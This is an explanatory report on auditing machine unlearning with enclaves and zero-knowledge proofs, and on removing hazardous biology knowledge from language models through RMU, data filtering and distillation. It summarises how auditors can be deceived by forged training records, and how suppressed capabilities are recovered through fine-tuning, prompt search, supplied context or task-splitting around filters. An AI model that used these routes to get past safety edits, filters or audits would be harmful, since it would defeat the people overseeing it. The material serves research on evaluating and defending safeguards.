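A widely used version of SGX gave programs only about 94 megabytes of protected memory, while the records in one shard took up 133 megabytes. The system therefore stores records and checkpoints outside the enclave, with checksums that reveal tampering. The enclave holds an index and a filter containing a short fingerprint of each record that training may use. When someone deletes a record, the enclave removes its fingerprint from the filter. Because the fingerprints are short, about 0.3% of absent records would appear to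 be in the filter, so the enclave also marks the deletion in its index. It keeps a secret random number for each checkpoint, which stops the company from substituting an older version.

Weng and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network on shopping records split into five shards of 56,073 records each. They ran only one shard, since the others would work the same way. Its model was 95.14% accurate, and the additional index and filter took up about 3 megabytes. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor, whereas developers train large models on GPUs, and they left combining enclaves with GPUs to future work. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, now have a protected mode, which removes part of this obstacle.

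The auditor has to trust Intel and assume that the programs in the enclave have no bugs. Weng and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which extract secret keys from an enclave by observing its memory use, for example. Anyone who obtained the signing key could sign false statements. This risk matters more here than in many other uses of SGX, because the party being audited owns the machine.

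### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't have to trust a hardware maker. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here, the statement is that running the agreed training program on the committed dataset produces the committed model. The company can always prove this if it is true, and has practically no chance of doing so if it is false.

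To make such a proof, the company first translates the program into a long list of small equations. For the calculation e = (a + b) × c, it introduces an intermediate value d and shows that d = a + b and e = d × c. Training a small model takes millions of these equations. The proof system combines them so that an error in any of them would almost certainly make the proof fail.

The equations use numbers with a fixed number of digits, so each calculation has exactly one correct result. The auditor therefore doesn't need to allow for reproduction error, but the company has to train the model using this arithmetic from the start.

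Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, apply these proofs to deletion. The company keeps a list of hashed training records and another of hashed deleted records. With every update, it publishes commitments to both lists and to the model, and proves that

- the agreed program produced the new model
- no record is on both lists
- the list of deleted records hasn't lost any entries.

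A person who asked for deletion also receives a proof that their record is on the deleted list, and so can't be on the training list. Someone also has to check every later update, because otherwise the company could prove the deletion today and put the record back next month. Users can leave these checks to an auditor they trust.

Eisenhofer and colleagues measured the cost on 100 artificial records of ten numbers each, with three epochs of training:

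| Computation | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training a linear model | 4 min 32 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Retraining it without 10 records | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Subtracting the recorded updates of 10 records | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Gradient ascent on 10 records | 53 s | 20 s |
| Training a network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The network in the last row has about 50 weights, and a laptop could train it in a fraction of a second. Llama 3.1 70B has over a billion times as many weights. Another version of the proof system cuts the checking time for a linear model to one second but raises the proving time to about 34 minutes. It also requires about eight minutes of preparation by the user before checking. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which proposes proofs for approximate unlearning, calls proving full retraining impractical.

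Proofs for subtraction and gradient ascent take less time but establish less, because either method can leave traces of a record even when the company carries it out correctly.

### Taking away the choice of minibatches

As Thudi and colleagues conceded, a valid proof of training doesn't rule out forging, because the company may have picked its minibatches to reproduce the old updates. *zkUnlearner* argues that neither the enclave system nor the proofs of Eisenhofer and colleagues solve this problem. The criticism is a little too broad, because Eisenhofer and colleagues treat training as a deterministic program with public settings. These can include a random seed, which would stop the company from picking each minibatch freely. But the company is allowed to generate the settings, so it could try many seeds before proposing one.

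*zkUnlearner* uses a verifiable random function to prevent the company from choosing which records go into each minibatch. The company holds a secret key and registers a matching public one. When it applies the function to an agreed input, such as the training step number, it gets a random-looking number and a proof that this number came from its key. These numbers determine the contents of each minibatch.

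A forger free to choose any minibatch of 10 from 1,024 records would have about 3 × 10²³ that exclude the deleted record. Under the random function, each epoch has only 103 minibatches, and the company can't choose them. One could still resemble an old minibatch by chance, and *zkUnlearner* leaves open how likely that is. The company also has to register its key before it can test the results. Otherwise, it could try thousands of keys and keep the one that makes forging easiest.

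Random selection doesn't help if the retain set contains a record with almost the same gradient as the deleted one, since training will use that record anyway. *zkUnlearner* therefore requires the company to prove, for every record in a minibatch, whether its gradient lies within a fixed distance of the deleted record's. Records within that distance are treated as suspicious.

It is less clear what should happen to a suspicious record. It may belong to someone who wants the company to use it, and if the company had to remove it, people could abuse deletion requests to get rid of other people's data. Exact unlearning doesn't require removing it. False alarms would probably be common, since late in training most gradients are close to zero and therefore close to each other.

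To delete a record, *zkUnlearner* leaves the committed dataset unchanged and switches the record off. Each record has a bit b(i), which is 1 if the company may use it and 0 if someone has deleted it. For training on the whole dataset, the average gradient becomes

[b(1) × g(1) + … + b(N) × g(N)] / [b(1) + … + b(N)]

In the one-weight model with the numbers 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the average gradient at w = 0 is −2. If the bit for the 3 is 0, the average becomes −1.75, the same as if the 3 had never been there. At the next deletion, the company has to multiply the new bits by the old ones, so a 0 can never become a 1 again. The bits stay hidden, so other users don't learn which records the company deleted, or how many. In the two models tested, this added 1.6% or less to the number of equations.

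For a network with about 40 weights, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. The system needs a setup procedure, and whoever runs it must destroy the secret values it uses, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs of false statements.

Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Repeating the last two stages for shard 7 in the shopping example, with minibatches of 50, takes 2,250 steps, which would take about 35 minutes to prove for this tiny network. The network that Weng and colleagues trained on shopping records has about 77,000 weights. If proving time also grew in proportion to the number of weights, the proof for one deletion from that network would take almost seven weeks on the same computer. This is a rough estimate, and better hardware would shorten the time, but such slow proofs make enclaves more attractive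 for now.

### One deletion under audit

Suppose the company with 20 shards combines the design of Weng and colleagues with verifiable minibatches, and a customer then asks it to delete her record from slice 4 of shard 7.

1. Before training, the company assigned all records to shards and slices with a public random seed and published a commitment to the result. The customer received a receipt showing that this commitment places her record in slice 4 of shard 7.
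2. During training, the enclave signed a statement for each model that it had learned only from its own shard. The company published fingerprints of the 20 models and their checkpoints.
3. After the request, the company publishes a commitment to the new dataset and proves that only the customer's record is missing.
4. The enclave loads the checkpoint from stage 3, confirms that its fingerprint matches the published one, and repeats stages 4 and 5. The verifiable random function selects the minibatches.
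5. The company publishes the fingerprint of the new model 7. The auditor checks the enclave's signature and confirms that the other 19 fingerprints are the same as before.
6. The auditor sends the service some test inputs. With each answer, the enclave signs a statement of which models produced it.

The new fingerprint by itself proves very little, because changing one weight in the ninth decimal place would also produce a completely different fingerprint. The auditor needs the signature to know that the model came from retraining.

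The statements from the original training are just as important. Without them, the company could show that it had retrained model 7, but not that the record had stayed out of model 3. In the experiments of Eisenhofer and colleagues, proving the original training took most of the computation when the unlearning method itself needed little. To save this computation, they suggest leaving out the proof where users trust the initial training, for example in a medical study that collects data only once. The audit then has to assume that the provider was honest in that part of the process.

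Even a perfect audit would show only that the company followed SISA. SISA is exact only if people's deletion requests don't depend on the published models, and Weng and colleagues exclude requests that do.

### What such an audit leaves open

The audit tracks individual records, but other records may contain the same information. Eisenhofer and colleagues give every record an identifier, so the same photograph uploaded by two users counts as two records. A dishonest company could delete a record and add it again under an invented user's name. A public log of all additions would reveal exact copies, but a match would not prove dishonesty, because an honest user might have the same photograph. Changing a single pixel also produces a different hash, so comparing hashes would miss near-copies.

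Data can also enter through a base model. Weng and colleagues start from public initial weights. If those weights were pretrained on data that included the customer's record, the record would still influence the model even though every statement in the audit was true. The company would also need to prove how it trained the base model, which would usually be the largest computation.

These systems do not show that the company has destroyed the old model. Weng and colleagues explicitly exclude copies of data and models from their analysis. A company could keep the old weights on another machine, use them internally, or train a future model on their outputs.

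The audited model may not be the one that customers use. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to separate methods for proving predictions. Weng and colleagues' enclave signs predictions, and a second enclave can monitor them continuously so that customers don't have to check every answer. This works for customers whose requests go through the enclave, but the company could still serve others from an unmonitored copy.

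### What authorities can demand

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, European data-protection authorities can already audit a company, access its premises and data-processing equipment, and order it to provide any information they need for their work. They can also order it to comply with a person's erasure request. A company that violates people's rights under the regulation can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

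Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand source code, shard lists and any training logs that exist. Article 5 also requires a company to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's principles. The European Data Protection Board applied this requirement to AI in its 2024 opinion. If a company claims that its model is anonymous but its documentation doesn't allow the authority to confirm that it took effective measures to anonymize the model, the authority may conclude that the company has failed in its duty of accountability. By analogy, a company that claims to have unlearned someone's data should expect to have to document the unlearning. But the GDPR doesn't mention checkpoints, enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs, or specify which unlearning methods are acceptable.

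Weng and colleagues report that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the US Federal Trade Commission have taken the view that a company that receives a deletion request must retrain or delete the model. The European board's opinion is more flexible and asks authorities to choose a proportionate measure in each case.

California gives consumers a right to have businesses delete their personal information. For enforcement in the United States, Hutson and colleagues look to the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice and state attorneys general. They propose matching the remedy to the harm, from unlearning particular data to deleting the whole model. They also advise companies to use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, because these methods give them a record they can defend in an audit, and to keep output filters for everyday safety.

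An authority can demand every record a company has, but if the company didn't publish a fingerprint of its dataset before training, an order issued after a complaint will produce only the company's later account of which data it used.

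## Why deleting documents is not the same as removing a capability

An audit of the training procedure can support a claim about a model's history, such as that the company retrained it without certain documents, but it can't settle what the model is able to do, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

### Two models

Suppose a developer finds 50 papers on making a virus spread more easily, removes them from the training data and retrains the model from scratch. The remaining data still includes virology textbooks, from which the new model infers much of the papers' content. The developer can truthfully claim that the new model wasn't trained on the papers, but not that it can't produce the information in them.

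A second developer leaves the papers in its training data. Its model is small and was trained on each paper only once, among billions of other documents. It can't recall the methods, and it can't apply them even when a user pastes a paper into the prompt. If the author of one of the papers asks for deletion, this developer still has to handle the request, even though the model is no use to someone planning an attack.

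Deleting a text doesn't always stop a model from reproducing it, even though exact wording ought to be harder to infer than a general method. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a language model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. They removed every exact copy from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Some remained in the data as near-copies or shorter fragments, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the share fell to about 1%.

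Most of the 40% therefore probably came from incomplete deletion, not inference. The result is weak evidence that models can reconstruct missing papers, but it does show that a claim about what a model was trained on depends on how much overlap counts as the same document. Liu and colleagues also built datasets that taught a model to complete a text even though no long stretch of it appeared in the data. A company could use this method to keep a document's content while truthfully reporting that the document is gone.

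### How much would have to go

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the two goals different names. "Untraining" aims for a model like one retrained without the forget set. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, aims for a model like one retrained without any example of the unwanted behaviour, including those the developer hasn't found. If 1,000 training documents teach a procedure and the developer has identified 50, untraining aims to match a model trained on the other 950, which may reproduce the procedure just as well. Unlearning has to generalize from the 50 to match a model trained on none of the 1,000. The paper cites earlier experiments in which methods that worked when researchers knew all the corrupted examples failed badly when they knew only some of them.

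Even the stronger goal is defined by training history, in this case the hypothetical history of a model that saw none of the 1,000 documents. Such a model might still derive the procedure from textbooks, and the definition would then require the unlearned model to keep that ability. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that unlearning shouldn't suppress anything the retrained model can do. A developer who imitates retraining faithfully may therefore have to preserve the ability that its safety team wants to remove.

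The developer could widen the forget set until the ability disappears, but it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Removing all of it would ruin the model for many harmless purposes. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours that come from an identifiable part of the training data, and some hazardous abilities may not come from any such part.

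### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect deletion can't control what people do with a model that reasons well. Two of them, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, had also worked on the 2021 critique of unlearning. They leave privacy aside and consider only developers who want to stop a model from performing some task. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

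1. The most thorough removal possible gives a model that never trained on the forbidden information. No unlearning method can remove more than that.
2. Complex knowledge consists of simpler facts. In their toy example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops.
3. A developer who forbids tigers can remove the concept of a tiger, but has to keep "cat", "big" and "striped" because permitted questions about cats and zebras need them.
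4. Language models can learn from their prompts. A user can define a term or describe a task, and a capable model will apply the description without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.
5. A user can therefore write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model will reason about tigers as if it had never forgotten them.

They call this "ununlearning", and conclude that developers also have to filter what users ask and what the model answers.

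Whether step 4 holds depends on the model and the task. Shumailov and colleagues support it with examples rather than their own experiments, and concede that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later tested the step on language models trained from scratch on data without hazardous biology. The models did well on questions about that biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

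Step 1 holds only if "removal" means imitating a model that never saw the data. An edit can go further and damage a model's ability to use the information even when the prompt supplies it. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) found that imperfect unlearning can reduce the problem, whereas Shumailov and colleagues expected it to make the problem worse. Peng's team taught two language models about fictitious authors, used six approximate methods to remove some of the authors, and then asked about those authors with the answer supplied in the prompt. On the smaller model, the methods lowered the scores by 15.5% to 100%. When asked how one author wrote about his native Kuwait, a model edited with one of the methods only repeated the syllable "den".

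Peng and colleagues treat this as a fault, because a user may have good reason to paste in a document that the company deleted from the model. They added a term to the unlearning objective that rewards the model for using supplied text as the original model did. For three of the methods, this raised the smaller model's average score from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1. A developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge might prefer to keep the fault, but the edited model would then differ from a retrained one, which could use the supplied text normally. The tests also didn't include users trying to get around the fault.

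### What the user has to know already

Anyone who can tell a model that a tiger is a big striped cat already knows what a tiger is. Someone who lacks hazardous knowledge can't supply it to the model, so removing that knowledge from the model can still hinder them. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models that search the web. If the information is easy to find, the user could find it alone, so the model adds little.

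Sometimes, though, a user only needs to describe the goal. In another example from Shumailov and colleagues, a developer has removed every use of the word "bomb", so the user asks for a substance with certain properties, and the model derives a recipe from the chemistry it has retained. Deleting a word is a crude form of removal, and also deleting the chemistry of explosives would leave the model with less information for deriving the recipe.

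A user may also have a document without understanding it. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who got a recipe for a toxic molecule from another source. The model might explain the parts this person can't follow, or supply one missing step that is harmless by itself. A search engine would be a poor substitute here.

How much harder removal makes misuse therefore depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues roughly estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to collect good data for training the knowledge back in. They base this on the WMDP questions and documents, a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, which cost over $200,000 to produce. They don't know how much data an attacker would need.

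They also see a use for a model's ability to learn from supplied text. A company that runs a model on its own servers could leave sensitive biological information out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and open that database only to researchers it trusts.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which keeps data from influencing the weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. A developer can suppress outputs by training the model further or putting a filter around it. Neither removal nor suppression fully determines what the model may generate.

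The image generator CommonCanvas is a real case like the Spiderman example. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it can still draw Mickey Mouse because people had shared their own photographs of him. Deleting a patient's records can also fail to protect their privacy. If a model has learned from many similar people, a user can enter the patient's address and age, and the model may correctly guess an illness.

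Suppressed information can come out in response to an unusual prompt. To recognize hazardous biology, a filter may need a second model that contains some knowledge of it, so the service as a whole still contains that knowledge even if the company removed it from the main model. Shumailov and colleagues, who recommend filters, admit that users can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions. A malicious user can also learn from refusals which recipes are worth pursuing. And anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them without the filter.

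Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers to judge developers by whether they took reasonable steps, and to treat unlearning as one tool among several. That advice is sensible because neither removal nor suppression can provide guarantees. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much a particular removal reduces the risk, and can't estimate that from examples of failure.

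In their later reply to this debate, Yoon and colleagues agree that if the only danger is that users of a service will see the information, it is often enough for the model not to answer. That isn't enough if the knowledge has to stay gone after someone modifies the model.

### How far the forging argument carries over

Forging shows that different data can produce the same weights, so the weights can't settle whether a model was trained on particular documents. A safety tester doesn't need to know that to assess what the model can do, because its abilities depend on the weights and not on the data that produced them. If one company trained on the 50 virus papers and another arrived at identical weights without them, both models would respond to every prompt in the same way, apart from random choices during sampling. They would be equally dangerous.

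A perfect forgery would undermine a developer's hope that deletion had made the model safe, because it would show that the retain set alone could have produced the same model with all its abilities.

Forged training records still matter when a developer uses them as evidence of what a model can do, for example by arguing that the model can't know much virology because the developer filtered virology out of the training data. If the records are false, this argument fails, although the model might still be harmless.

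In principle, then, a model's weights determine what it can do with a given set of tools, but nobody knows how to work this out from the weights or can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. One success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that one attempt didn't work. If 300 randomly chosen prompts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such prompts would succeed. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and may need only one that works.

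Whether a capability appears to be gone also depends on the kind of test. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), an edit mostly taught a model to refuse hazardous requests. The model's compliance with those requests fell by 91.4%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about computer security only fell from 49.3% to 48.0%.

Testers can also wrongly conclude that a model has kept deleted information. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* warns that a very strong attack can force a model to produce arbitrary text, whether or not the model has retained it. A model fine-tuned on the deleted papers may also answer questions about them only because it learned them during the test. Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of a model retrained without the data. If the edited model recovers faster, it had probably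 kept some of the deleted information. Fast recovery is a safety concern even when both models recover equally fast, because an attacker with the weights and the papers could do the same fine-tuning.

### Matching the audit to the claim

| Claim | Suitable audit | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The company didn't use these documents | An audit of the training procedure, with a fingerprint of the dataset published before training | The documents appear in the committed dataset |
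| The model behaves as if it had never seen them | A comparison with retrained models, including on skills the documents may have taught | A difference larger than retrained models show among themselves |
| The model can't help with a task | Attempts by skilled testers to get help from the model itself, with relevant documents in the prompt and with fine-tuning if attackers could do it | One useful answer beyond what the tester supplied |
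| The service won't give out the information | Attempts to get it from the complete service, including its filters | One answer that gets through |

For the second claim, retraining a large language model may cost too much. In that case, Yoon and colleagues suggest using a checkpoint from before the documents entered training, or a smaller retraining study, as long as the developer explains what the substitute can and can't show.

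Membership inference is a poor test of the third claim. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model may show no sign of having trained on the 50 documents in the forget set and still be able to reproduce the procedure, which it learned from the other 950.

Testers of the third claim must also decide which users to imitate. If they only type questions into a website and fail to elicit the capability, they learn little about what a biologist could do with downloaded weights and a folder of papers.

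## What the evidence shows about removing hazardous knowledge

A developer that wants a model without hazardous knowledge can edit the trained model, leave the relevant documents out of training, or confine what the model learns from them to a part that can be deleted later. Researchers have tested each approach, mostly on biology. The results differ most in how much further training it takes to restore the knowledge.

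### Editing a finished model

Most experiments on editing use the WMDP questions, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. There are 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the researchers asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that the model could help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

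Their editing method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), works on activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. For each token of hazardous text, it penalizes

‖new activation − c × u‖²

where u is a random direction, chosen once, and c sets how far to push. For each token of ordinary text, it penalizes

‖new activation − original activation‖²

The developer multiplies the second penalty by a weight, adds it to the first, and trains three layers of the model to reduce the total. Hazardous text then produces large, meaningless activations that later layers can't use, while the activations for ordinary text stay almost unchanged.

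| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

Guessing would score 25%. The edit was imprecise, since Zephyr also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

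Early tests suggested that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained to identify the correct answer from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. But the search covered only one question from each subject. Li and colleagues themselves noted that RMU changes only three layers, so it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

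### How much came back

Later tests confirmed that doubt. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that Zephyr answered 64.4% of the biology questions correctly before RMU and 29.9% afterwards. The paper's most effective method brought accuracy back to 64.7% without changing any weights, so the edited weights must still have contained the answers. A little further training on harmless text, which could not have taught the model the answers, also restored most of the accuracy.

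Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on a copy of Zephyr that they had only trained to refuse such questions. Its highest score in the main comparison was 57.3%. By that measure, RMU was no harder to reverse than ordinary refusal training.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish knowledge that a model had kept from knowledge that it learned again during the test. They start from a definition. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An edit has removed the answer only if the edited weights would have had the same distribution had the other year been correct. In symbols,

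I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the edited weights, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Like exact unlearning, this definition compares distributions, but it concerns a fact instead of a set of documents.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and edit the model to remove them all. They then train the edited model on 628 of the facts and test it on 157 others. If it answers those correctly, it must have kept the answers, because the extra training didn't supply them.

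After the same extra training as the original model, models edited with RMU, gradient ascent or training on wrong answers reached at least 88% of its accuracy on knowledge from pretraining. That percentage includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, an edited model at 88% of that accuracy would score about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the edited model would have kept about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

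The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before removing them. Two of the three methods stayed below 35% on these. Many studies test unlearning on fictitious facts planted in a model, which may make it look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining, the usual source of hazardous knowledge.

Deeb and Roger's test can't prove that a fact is gone. A model might suppress each fact in a different way, so training the model on some of them wouldn't recover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts.

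### What a low score means

A flaw in the WMDP questions affects how to read all these results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, and a model that knew no hazardous biology could still learn this trick. A score of about 30% after an edit may therefore mean that the edit disrupted how the model processes such questions, rather than removed its knowledge. The gibberish from the edited Yi-34B fits this explanation. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also warns that methods of this type can produce nonsense instead of cleanly removing a capability.

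*UnlearningSoup* (2026) still measures the removal of hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP, using the same Zephyr model that Li and colleagues edited in 2024. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests thirteen unlearning methods on models that act as agents, points out that weight-editing methods generally assume that a model's answers to a set of questions are enough to show what knowledge remains.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may need hazardous knowledge to avoid causing harm, a problem that better tests wouldn't solve. For example, a model that can no longer recognize a security flaw may write one into a customer's program. The developer may also need several rounds of editing, because people keep discovering new ways a harmful capability can appear, and each round starts from a model that the previous round has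 already damaged. Barez and colleagues consider privacy requests the most promising use of unlearning, since the developer can identify the data involved.

### Making an edit last

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why edits are so easy to reverse, and found a way to make them last longer. They trained a small language model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically.

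A formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than a model that had never seen the language, although their outputs had matched before this training. The first model's weights still held much of the language. A company could therefore truthfully say that its model behaved as if it had never seen certain data, even though an attacker with the weights could recover the knowledge with little training.

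The result changed when the imitating model started from random weights. It then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and here it passed on the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. The same approach worked when the teacher was instead a bilingual model edited with an ordinary unlearning method. It also worked for removing multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic, though less well when the first edit had been poor.

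Distillation from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues damage the edited model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + α × β × random weights

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from scratch. More damage makes the knowledge harder to recover but takes longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the model resisted relearning about as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computation. That is a modest reduction, but the developer has to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require labelling all of it.

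The evidence is weaker for realistic knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, the method slowed the recovery of WMDP knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. A large developer would have the resources to use more.

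*RepSelect* (2026) edits selected internal representations and tests whether the unlearning survives fine-tuning. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), the developer specifies what the model should keep and makes it forget everything else, because nobody can list every harmful request in advance. This seems better suited to a model with a narrow purpose than to a general assistant, whose developer would have to list everything useful.

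### Leaving the documents out

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering the training data and pretraining models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for about 6,000 terms typical of hazardous biology. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them.
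2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it judges hazardous.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, the first stage cleared about 90% of more than 400 million documents, and the whole filter added less than 1% to training computation. They also tested a stricter version that skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the total.

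The filtered models kept their general abilities. To rule out shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer, O'Brien and colleagues also measured the probability the models assigned to each answer without showing them the alternatives. By this measure, the filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions.

They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring back any of the knowledge. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that edits a finished model by scrambling its activations on harmful text.

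Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests, but not for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues ran each of these attacks in about 17 hours on two GPUs and acknowledge that running one for longer would cost little more. Anyone able to run the first hundred steps could probably run thousands, so collecting good data is probably the greater obstacle.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also stopped models from using a hazardous passage in the prompt. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either one alone, but none of the models tested withstood further training together with a helpful passage in the prompt.

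The researchers also tried adding false information about hazardous biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This did not clearly work better than filtering alone and often raised the model's scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught it the subject's vocabulary.

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It works less well for tendencies such as producing insults, which a model can pick up without specialist facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful and toxic content, and found that these models did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. So a developer's success in filtering out virology is little evidence that filtering will work against a different kind of harm.

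### What a filter misses

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter finds 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), and that 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). If those rates held for a dataset with 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would remove 980 of them and miss 20, and would also remove about 1,250 harmless documents.

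20 missed documents may matter more in a larger model. Larger models learn more from each example, so Shilov and colleagues worry that even a few could teach them something dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) is more encouraging. It tests removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering, models of 1.8 billion weights needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of performance on medical text. The effect grew with model size.

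The two positions are compatible. A filter can greatly slow a model's learning of a broad subject like medicine and still miss the one document that contains a critical method. Average performance on medical text would barely reflect that document's effect.

Researchers at Anthropic also tested filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, with no loss of useful abilities. This measure counts only the part of the score above chance. On a test with four options, where guessing scores 25%, a fall from 34% to 31% would count as 33% because the lead over guessing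 shrinks from nine points to six. O'Brien (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*) considers Anthropic's results similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*. Anthropic's results also support filtering, but a reduction of one third leaves most of the measured knowledge in place.

### Keeping hazardous documents together

Filtering also deprives legitimate researchers of the knowledge. A developer might prefer to train on the documents but keep their influence separate, as SISA does with shards. This only helps if the hazardous documents are together. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and the developer assigns every document at random to one of 20 shards. The chance that a particular shard receives none is

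(19/20)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³

If a developer splits 1,000 hazardous documents randomly among 20 shards, each shard will contain about 50 on average, and every shard will almost certainly contain some. Removing the documents would then mean retraining all 20 models. If the developer puts all 1,000 in one shard, it has to retrain or discard only one model. Distribution-aware sharding similarly groups records by how likely they are to be deleted.

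To isolate hazardous documents in one shard, the developer has to recognize them before training, and will miss some. If it puts 980 of 1,000 such documents in one of 20 shards and the other 20 are spread at random across the remaining 19, between 12 and 13 of those 19 shards will contain at least one on average. Discarding the model trained on the 980 doesn't remove what the other models learned from the missed documents. When the models vote on an output, those that lack a piece of information may outvote the one that has it, but someone with the weights could run that model alone.

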